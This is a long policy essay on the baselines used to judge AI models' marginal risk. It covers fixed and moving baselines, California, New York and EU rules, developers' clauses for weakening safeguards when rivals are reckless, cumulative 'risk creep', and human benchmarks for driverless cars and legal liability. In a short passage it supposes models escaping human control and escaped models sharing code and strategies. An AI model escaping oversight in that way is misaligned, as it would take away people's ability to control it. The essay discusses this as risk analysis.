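Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares pre-AI and current-tools baselines, which differ in whether they contain modern AI. The Frontier Model Forum's fixed and moving standards differ in whether they change over time. These are separate distinctions, and there are real examples of all four combinations. People often treat them as one because a fixed date usually falls before powerful models arrived.

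| | Fixed at a date | Moves with the present |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI models | OpenAI's tools of 2021 | Anthropic's 2023 baseline of search engines and textbooks |
| AI models included | Anthropic's 2026 example of the best models of 2023 | Microsoft's currently available tools, with open-weight models |

The labels are slightly imprecise in borderline cases. Alaga and Chen count 2023-level technology as "pre-AI", so they would put Anthropic's recent example in the upper row.

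A fixed baseline is easy to understand and lets readers compare models released years apart. The Frontier Model Forum mainly objects that one careful company could fall behind while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the chance of some biological attack was 1% in 2021, cheaper laboratory equipment has since raised it to 3%, and a new model raises it to 3.5%. The risk has grown by 2.5 percentage points since 2021, but the model added only 0.5.

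That is a good argument against a fixed date, but it does not show that other companies' models belong in the baseline. A baseline of today's equipment, books and websites, with no AI, would correctly give half a point if this were the first model to matter. It would also still count AI's total contribution as later models arrived. The difficulty with this baseline is practical, as it is for the control groups in uplift trials.

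A baseline that includes existing AI and shifts over time is the most realistic guide to what one more release would change. Alaga and Chen warn that such a baseline can make every model look safe while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies in most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against set criteria and a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use several baselines, some of which shift.

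It is also unclear whether a company's own earlier models belong in the baseline, as GovAI noted in 2024. If they do, a company that releases models often could unintentionally stay within the limit on each release while the total increase grew far beyond it.

Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Some companies' frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival has weak ones.

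### What California's exclusions cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but does not ban any model. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

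The statute excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get that information in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, a category wider than the large frontier models that the law regulates. A rival's chatbot, a small model that anyone can download, and the developer's own model from last year therefore don't count as public sources. The legislature has answered GovAI's question about whose models belong in the baseline by excluding all foundation models, whoever developed them.

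But the exclusion has no cutoff date, so information published on a website yesterday can count as public. California therefore has the same combination as Anthropic's first policy, a baseline that moves over time and leaves out AI. This fits the argument about cheaper laboratory equipment rather well. A developer does not have to answer for knowledge that other people have published since 2021, but it can't excuse itself by pointing to another AI company.

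The phrase "substantially similar form" is likely to cause the most argument. Suppose 40 scientific papers each contain one piece of a procedure, and a model puts the pieces together in the right order. The developer can fairly say that every fact was already public. A critic can reply that finding and combining the pieces was the hard part, and that nobody had published the assembled procedure in a similar form. The critic seems to have the better reading, because if public facts were enough, the exclusion would hardly need the word "form".

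The word "source" raises a newer problem when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website. The website is not a foundation model, even though one wrote the text, so the exclusion, read literally, would protect every later model that gave the same answer. AI output could gradually enter a baseline that the legislature had tried to keep free of it, much as AI-written pages reach the control groups of uplift trials. A court could avoid this by tracing the text back to the model that wrote it, but people often cannot tell where text on the web came from.

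This exclusion applies only to information. A cyberattack that a model carries out by itself is not excluded just because a manual describes the method. A separate exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If criminals break into a hospital network with a commercial hacking tool and use a model only to translate the ransom note, the model's contribution is probably not material. It looks material if the model found the flaw that let them in. The wording does not expressly require that the attack would have failed without the model, so the availability of an equally good rival is not automatically a defense.

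### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different comparison. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered critical harm that a model caused or materially enabled. If a person used the model to do the harm, it counted only if several conditions were met, including that a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. In this comparison, the model still exists and only its safeguards change, so it is closer to the comparison in a negligence case than to the one in an uplift trial.

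Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's, which it did in 2026. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so a developer in New York probably cannot avoid it by arguing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to Meta's edited scope. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Evidence that a model is only as capable as the leading ones is therefore a reason to apply the rules to it.

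The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the act, describes chemical and biological risk partly as significantly lowering the barriers for people with bad intentions, but it does not specify which tools those people are assumed to have already. Elsewhere, the Code lets a company do less testing, for example by skipping independent outside evaluators, if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A dangerous rival model therefore can't serve as the reference, whereas under a current-tools baseline it would make a new model look better, because it would already have raised the risk.

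The Code's security rules are more lenient. A company need not meet the Code's standard for protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from it. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether companies may compare their models with rivals' in the same way when they assess safety risks.

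### One answer under each wording

Suppose a new model helps beginners correct a failed step in growing a known, dangerous pathogen. Evaluators run a trial with a harmless substitute, and 30% of beginners succeed with the model's answer. With ordinary websites and textbooks, 12% succeed, and 12% would also have succeeded with the tools of 2021. With the best AI models of 2023, 14% succeed. Assume that this step is the main obstacle to a weapon and that a gain of ten percentage points counts as significant. The ten-point threshold is invented, because the companies use terms such as "meaningful" and "material".

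The table covers two versions of the case. In one, a rival's downloadable model already gives nearly the same answer, and 29% of beginners succeed with it. In the other, no such model exists, but a website published in 2025 contains nearly the same answer, and 29% of beginners succeed with that.

| Wording | If a rival's downloadable model gives the answer | If a website from 2025 gives the answer |
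|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Crossed: 30 − 12 = 18 points | Not crossed: 30 − 29 = 1 point |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Crossed: 18 points | Crossed: 18 points |
| Anthropic, 2026, with its 2023 example extended to known weapons | Crossed: 30 − 14 = 16 points | Unclear, because the example dates the AI models but not the websites |
| Meta, 2025 (highest threshold) | Not crossed: the model is not unique | Not crossed: the model is not needed |
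| Microsoft, 2025 | Not crossed: 1 point | Not crossed: 1 point |
| Amazon, 2025 | 1 or 18 points, depending on whether the rival is an "existing tool" | Not crossed: 1 point |
| California's SB 53 | The information exclusion does not apply | The information exclusion applies |
| EU Code of Practice | No exclusion for the answer | No exclusion for the answer |

Where the exclusion does not apply, the rest of the definition in California's law must still be met, including a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The European company couldn't use the exemption from the security rules on these figures either, because the exemption is for inferior models and its model is slightly better than the downloadable one at this task.

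Beginners succeed 30% of the time in every row, so the wordings differ on responsibility, not on how dangerous the answer is. If the company withheld its model while the rival's model or the website remained available, the rate would fall by only one percentage point. This is the best argument for Microsoft's wording, because safeguards cost money and would achieve little here. The best argument for OpenAI's wording is that it treats companies with equally capable models alike. Under Microsoft's wording, the duty to add safeguards would depend on the order in which companies released their models. The first company to release a downloadable model that gave beginners a 29% success rate would have crossed the threshold, but a competitor that released the same model a month later would not.

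## Comparing a model with its rivals

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken the safeguards that a threshold requires, so a competitor's release can matter even after a model has crossed that threshold. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six compared their models with competitors' models, openly or by implication. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison in their thresholds or risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described when a rival's weaker safeguards could justify weakening their own.

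### The clauses of 2025

Anthropic's clause began as an emergency exception. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions, only in consultation with the government, if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The October 2024 revision removed the requirement of an emergency. The new clause, which Williams and colleagues quote from the May 2025 policy, applied when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

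OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, reasoning that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It set more conditions than Anthropic did. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

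The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but the rival can weaken it by weakening its own safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocks 40%. OpenAI could cut its rate to 45% and still meet the requirement. If the rival then switched its filter off, almost any filter would meet it, and only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent further cuts.

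OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without anyone invoking the clause, and only the clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but deleted that line in September. It kept a narrower provision that allows it to protect a model less against theft if the model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

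### Where the clauses stand in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It dropped both this commitment and the exception to it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July 2026 separates what the company expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

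Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It also describes its old policy as a commitment that applied regardless of what other developers did, which overlooks the exception.

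Anthropic no longer gives a competitor's carelessness as a reason to weaken its filters against known chemical and biological weapons. It plans to keep those protections at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. Competitors matter more for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead in such models, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. It does not promise to delay if a competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot show that the risk is contained. In a note on an April revision, Anthropic (2026) said that it can still pause in any circumstances.

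Anthropic may go ahead in that remaining case partly because its rivals are dangerous too. If it relies on this marginal argument and considers the industry's total risk high, it must use its next Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs the agreement of the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats these reports as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risk has become too high.

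These procedures are better than those in the 2025 clause, but the reasoning has the same weak point. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks by acting alone, but the other developers could, as could a government that regulates all of them. This is presumably why the company ties the argument to a duty to campaign for regulation.

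OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. This rule doesn't mention rivals, but the document leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later OpenAI still judged Astra under the old framework and linked to the April 2025 version, so the rival clause seems to have survived at least until then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that at the end of September the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

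In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for government measures to change the leading developers' incentives, combined with collective action among those developers, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

### If the help is available anyway

The argument for these clauses depends on the one-percentage-point difference in the pathogen example. If a perfect filter on the new model blocks 100 people with bad intentions and they all turn to the rival's downloadable model, 29 succeed instead of 30.

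The filter will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher, and it takes staff and computing power that could go to something more useful. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. If the burden makes a careful company fall behind, customers may move to the rival with no filter, and the careful company will have less influence over how the technology develops. On these assumptions, insisting on the filter seems merely symbolic, and the company might save more lives by spending the same money on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

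Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive. But they argue that, even if the two models are equally capable, misuse will stay the same after a company lowers its safeguards only if people who want to do harm know about the rival model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

They question the first condition because information about a model's dangerous abilities is often not public, so a would-be attacker may just use the best-known chatbot. They also question the second, although they think switching is probably easy in most cases. Moving from a chatbot on a website to a downloadable model can require suitable hardware and some technical skill, and an attacker who already uses one company's model may not bother to switch.

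The filter can prevent many more successes if these conditions fail even partly. Suppose only half of the 100 people know about the rival's model and can run it, while the other half use websites, with a 12% success rate. With the filter, an average of 14.5 people in the first group and 6 in the second succeed, for a total of 20.5. The filter now prevents 9.5 successes instead of one. If nobody finds the rival's model, the filter prevents 18. Under the clauses, the company would therefore need to estimate how attackers behave as well as what the rival's model can do.

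Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. Models have different strengths, so an attacker who uses two of them may achieve more than either could offer alone. One model might be good at planning experiments and the other at diagnosing why an experiment failed. If 45 in 100 beginners succeeded with both models, removing the filter from the second would raise the number of successes from 29 to 45. Testing each model separately would miss this increase, because only about 30 in 100 succeed with either model alone.

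### Judging someone else's model

A company that wants to use such a clause must first establish what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them anyway. Overestimating a rival's model, by contrast, would give a company a reason to be less careful.

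Published information about a rival is incomplete and may make its product look better than it is. Outsiders also can't see safeguards that a company keeps confidential or applies before release, so they can easily underestimate what a rival has done. Williams and colleagues point out that competitive pressure could push all of these errors in the same direction. A company under pressure to release has an interest in believing that its rival's model is dangerous and poorly safeguarded.

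OpenAI partly answers this objection by insisting on rigorous confirmation. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not, because it could apply to a developer that was merely on track to pass a threshold. Joint testing would help, and companies have collaborated on evaluations before. But a rival that cooperates with safety testing is probably not the kind of reckless developer the clauses are meant to address.

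### Harms that nobody shops for

The argument from availability depends on the user wanting harmful help and being willing to look for it elsewhere. It does not apply to accidents, because someone who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, or whose delusions it encourages, did not set out to be harmed and would not go to a second chatbot for that purpose.

Suppose a company has 100 million users and a rival has 50 million. Without safeguards, a chatbot seriously injures two users in every million, and with them it injures one in every two million. The company has safeguards and the rival doesn't, so the company's product injures 50 people and the rival's injures 100. If the company now copies its rival, its own product injures 200 people and the total doubles from 150 to 300. The company could have avoided the 150 additional injuries by keeping its safeguards, even though the rival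 had none.

The clauses cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't permit worse health advice. But some catastrophic risks resemble accidents. If a poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, that is no reason to think a second such model is harmless. If the two models' risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make the pair more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. But if both companies used the same training method and it had the same hidden flaw, the two models might fail together or not at all, and the second would add much less risk.

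Other industries apply the comparison with more care. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. It compares new systems with good practice, whereas the AI clauses compare them with a competitor that has failed to take precautions. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they find is in biology, where the added risk may seem low when one more laboratory works with a virus that several already study, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

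A court may also reject a defense that relies on a rival's failings. A company that once installed a safeguard can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen the danger. Some courts would hold each of several asbestos companies liable even though the dust from the others would have been enough to cause the disease.

### How small increases add up

Suppose every company could measure marginal risk perfectly and agreed not to release a model that raised the yearly chance of some attack by more than one percentage point. The risk starts at 1%, and several companies then release five models in turn.

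| Release | Chance of an attack | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Second | 2.7% | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Third | 3.5% | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Fourth | 4.4% | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Fifth | 5.2% | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |

All five releases stay within the limit when measured against a moving baseline, but only the first does when measured against the fixed one. The risk has grown more than fivefold, although no company has broken its promise or made a mistake.

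GAMAB also uses a moving baseline, but it permits no increase in risk, so approvals under it cannot drift this way. The drift in the table requires both a moving baseline and an allowance that resets each time. Companies that lower their safeguards one after another can produce the same drift without releasing new models, if each reduction looks small compared with the risk the earlier ones created.

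The allowance also rewards raising the risk in small steps. A model that raised the risk from 1% to 2.7% at once would break the one-point limit, while the first two releases in the table reach the same level and comply. The forum post that attacked marginal risk as an industry standard made this objection. A limit on how fast each developer may raise the risk would stop a company from getting around the one-point limit by dividing up its releases, but would not limit the total increase across companies. If ten companies each added one point a month, the risk would rise by ten points a month.

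The fixed baseline also has a fault. It blocks the second company, whose model added 0.9 points, but not the first, whose model added 0.8. The second company could reasonably call this unfair, since the increase from its competitor's model would count against it. A cap on the total would protect the public, but someone would have to decide how to divide it among the companies, and no company can do that for its rivals.

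### Three developers and an 89% risk

The commenter who answered that forum post invented a race in which dividing up the danger is even harder. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a deadly AI and a 10% chance of having made it safe, and the third adds only 2.88 points to a total risk of 89.28%. The arithmetic is right, and by the same method the first developer adds 72 points (0.8 × 0.9) and the second adds 14.4. The commenter can conclude that the post's author was wrong to expect each of three developers to account for about a third of the danger. When the total risk is this high, someone will probably build the system anyway, so one company's withdrawal achieves little. The post's author conceded the point, noting that the simple division works better when the risks are small.

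But the three developers are identical, so each can call itself "the third" and claim responsibility for only 2.88 points. Together they claim 8.64 of the 89.28 points. No company claims the other 80.64, although all three acting together could eliminate them. This supports the author's complaint about an industry-wide rule. If every developer applies the rule correctly, each may find its own contribution tolerable while the world faces an 89% chance of disaster. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination.

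It also leaves out competition. Suppose the third developer's arrival makes everyone hurry, which cuts each developer's chance of making its system safe from 10% to 5%. The chance that somebody succeeds is still 99.2%, so the total becomes 0.992 × 0.95, or 94.24%, and the third developer has added 7.84 percentage points. A developer that assumes its rivals' behavior is fixed will not count this effect.

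Another commenter replied that people at the leading companies believe they reduce the risk, and do not excuse themselves by saying they add only a little. Anthropic's argument about losing the ability to do safety research is of this kind. To test it with the same example, suppose the third developer is more careful, with a 50% chance of making its system safe against 10% for each of the others, and that all three are equally likely to finish first. The average chance of safety rises to about 23%, and the total risk falls to about 76%, roughly ten points lower than if the careful developer had stayed out.

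The benefit depends on how much more careful that developer is. A third competitor also makes it more likely that somebody succeeds, so the benefit disappears when the developer's own chance of safety drops to about 19%, still nearly twice that of its rivals. At 10%, the developer again adds 2.88 points. A company that joins the race to be the safe one therefore weakens its case for joining whenever it cites a rival's poor safeguards as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

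## When the baseline is a human doing the same job

When AI drives a car or reads a scan, the baseline is the person who would otherwise have done the job, who sometimes makes mistakes too. Driverless cars offer unusually good evidence for this comparison because police record human crashes and American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been in about 1,023 such crashes, compared with about 182 for Waymo's cars. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent.

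### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police records and official mileage figures for the same counties. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which set out the method, matches vehicle types, road types and locations. The current benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

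The choice of city for the human baseline has a large effect. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

The police also never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of human injury crashes at 32%, so Waymo counts each reported one as about 1.47 crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, but it makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag inflates, which were also 82% less frequent.

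The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles are in crashes, so it has to count human-driven vehicles in the same way. Comparing Waymo's figure with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

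The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers, using reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that many of these reports covered incidents a human driver would not report, such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a parking lot. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small.

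IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but a company's cars could have the same mix of crash types as human-driven cars and still crash twice as often.

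Evidence on deaths is also limited. At the national average of roughly one death per 74 million miles, fewer than four people would have died if humans had driven all of Waymo's miles, so Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

### Which human would have been driving

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because they are part of today's traffic. That is the right baseline for estimating how crashes would change if Waymo replaced a typical mile of local driving. But many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber, whose driver may be safer than average. Waymo says public data do not allow a comparison with these drivers. No one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, either, so Waymo compares its system with an attentive driver in studies of collision avoidance but not in its crash rates.

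When a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, a Waymo trip doesn't replace a trip with a human driver. A million Waymo miles of such trips add 0.67 expected injury crashes instead of preventing 3.1.

The baseline also depends on which car the human drives. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general and 86% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. The newer cars therefore had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. The newer cars can also brake or steer by themselves in some situations, so this "human"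 baseline already includes some automation.

For a weaker system, the choice of car could reverse the result. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this problem a "risk subsidy". Suppose people in ordinary cars have ten crashes per million miles, people in cars with automatic emergency braking have seven, and a computer driving those same cars has nine. The computer looks safer than people in ordinary cars, but only because its cars have automatic braking. Having the computer drive those cars instead of people adds two crashes per million miles.

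### When safer overall is the rule

Some safety rules, such as the GAMAB principle in European transport, make the existing system the official baseline. For the first driverless cars, the existing system is human driving. Once driverless cars are common, the existing system includes them too, so a later car that only matched human drivers could fall below the baseline.

Koopman and Widen describe similar rules for cars. A German ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Britain's Law Commission proposed in 2022 that one route to approval should require at least an equivalent level of safety.

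A rule about total harm can let a new system shift risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen give the extreme example of a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They would therefore require that no identifiable group become worse off. Waymo's figures show no sign of this among the groups it reports. Injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these categories are too broad to reveal a new danger to a small group such as road workers.

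### A crash that a human would have avoided

The 841 fewer injury crashes are a net figure. Waymo's cars may have avoided 841 crashes that human drivers would have had, and had 182 that human drivers would also have had. Or they may have avoided all 1,023 human crashes and had 182 new ones that no human driver would have had. Both would produce the same crash rates.

Koopman and Widen discuss a case based on a real robotaxi collision. At night, the robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding vehicle because it predicted that the vehicle would leave the road at a side street. The vehicle kept going straight, and the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its lane. Even if robotaxis are much safer than people on average, a careful human driver would probably have avoided this crash by letting the speeding vehicle pass before turning.

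This comparison has to hold the situation fixed until just before the decision to turn. If a person had driven the whole trip, they would have reached the intersection a few seconds earlier or later and might never have met the other vehicle. By that standard, changing the driver would have prevented nearly every crash, whether the original driver was a person or a computer. Even if a human would have avoided the crash, an injured person may still have to prove that the company was careless and that the crash would not have happened without that carelessness.

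Courts do not usually excuse a bad act because of a good record. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." They want the law to hold computer drivers to the same standard as human drivers and make the manufacturer responsible.

### Human error rates as a legal standard

Several legal scholars would have courts use human performance to help decide whether an AI was at fault. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that current liability rules discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. Someone injured by a human driver must usually prove negligence, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care. But a company that supplies a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning that it must pay even if it was careful. If a supplier shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott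 would have courts judge the machine's act under negligence rather than strict liability.

Abbott would reverse the comparison once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Courts would then judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a person driving at 40 miles an hour, and the driver hits the child. If the same car under computer control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that the law already holds people with slow reflexes to an ordinary driver's standard.

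He would compare what the person and the computer would have done in the same situation, rather than ask whether the person should have let the computer drive. Average safety records can mislead. If a driverless car is ten times safer than human drivers overall but only half as safe as them on ice, its overall record is a poor reason to blame someone for driving themselves on an icy road.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating an AI as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined average of all humans and AIs doing the same activity. Suppose people cause four injuries per million miles and the best AI causes one. If that AI drives 10% of all miles and people drive the rest, the average is 3.7, so a new AI that causes two would not be negligent. If the best AI drives 80%, the average falls to 1.6 and the new AI would be negligent.

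Diamantis rejects a purely human standard as too low, but when there is only one AI in the field, his test gives the same result as that standard. The average of the AI's rate and the human rate lies between the two, so the AI is worse than average only if it is worse than the humans. His test becomes more demanding only when better AIs enter the field.

These proposals can lead to different outcomes for the same accident. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, but its fleet has a fifth of the injury rate of human drivers. Under Diamantis's test, the AI was not negligent. Under Abbott's, the fleet's record only frees the company from strict liability, and the company would probably still lose the case because a reasonable driver would have stopped. The best argument for Diamantis's test is that it rewards companies for releasing AI that reduces injuries overall.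 But if a cheap software fix would have prevented the death, a company whose injury rate was already well below the human average would have little legal reason to make it. Injury rates therefore seem better suited to deciding whether to license a fleet than to deciding one victim's claim.

### When the human standard contains the AI

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes making developers answer for their models' mistakes, much as employers answer for their employees'. A court applying that proposal would need a way to decide whether a model was "negligent". Ramakrishnan notes that one could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, or a driverless car's with that of ordinary cars and eventually other driverless ones. He cites Mark Geistfeld's 2017 article on autonomous vehicles for the use of such comparisons in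 product liability.

His first objection is that the comparison can become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and it misdiagnoses a patient. A court that compares the model's error rate with the profession's is largely comparing the model with itself. The patient's claim against the developer fails, and she has to prove that her own doctor was negligent, which may be difficult if the doctor did what nearly every competent colleague does.

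In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone misread 10% of scans and a model misreads 6%. If 95% of doctors adopt the model and accept its answers, the profession's error rate falls to 6.2%. If a faulty update then raises the model's error rate to 9%, the profession's rate rises to 9.05%, so the model still looks slightly better than the human standard.

A court could use the few doctors who still work without AI, but they may be unusual, and keeping AI out of a comparison group is already hard in uplift trials. It could use records from before the model existed, but the faulty update would still pass, since its 9% error rate is below the doctors' 10%. Comparing the update with the model's previous version would catch the fault, because the error rate has risen by half, but the baseline would no longer be human.

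Ramakrishnan's second objection is that a general-purpose system may have no human reference group. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. No group of people does that combination of jobs. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether to include only those with the same design, computing power or tasks, and whether to count software that another company had added. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

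This objection is weaker when a general-purpose model does a familiar job. A model that reads scans, for example, can still be compared with radiologists. Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by asking whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A crash is usually easy to recognize, but in many jobs nobody can say how often the human was wrong. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *MARIA* describes a comparison method for such cases, in which evaluators accept the existing process as tolerable and look for differences between its observable behavior and the AI's.

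The method has three kinds of test. The first checks whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. The second measures capability through standard tests, speed or agreement with human reviewers. The third sets systems against each other in automatically scored games, for example to see which one persuades the other.

In *MARIA*'s case study, two people score each application to an organization from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ too much. The organization wanted to replace one of the first two with a language model. Both the human and AI reviewers gave stable scores when they repeated the work, but the AI was slightly more sensitive to rewording. It agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, and using it changed how often the third reviewer stepped in. Scores also shifted mildly in ways that might favor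 large suppliers. *MARIA* gives no figures for these findings.

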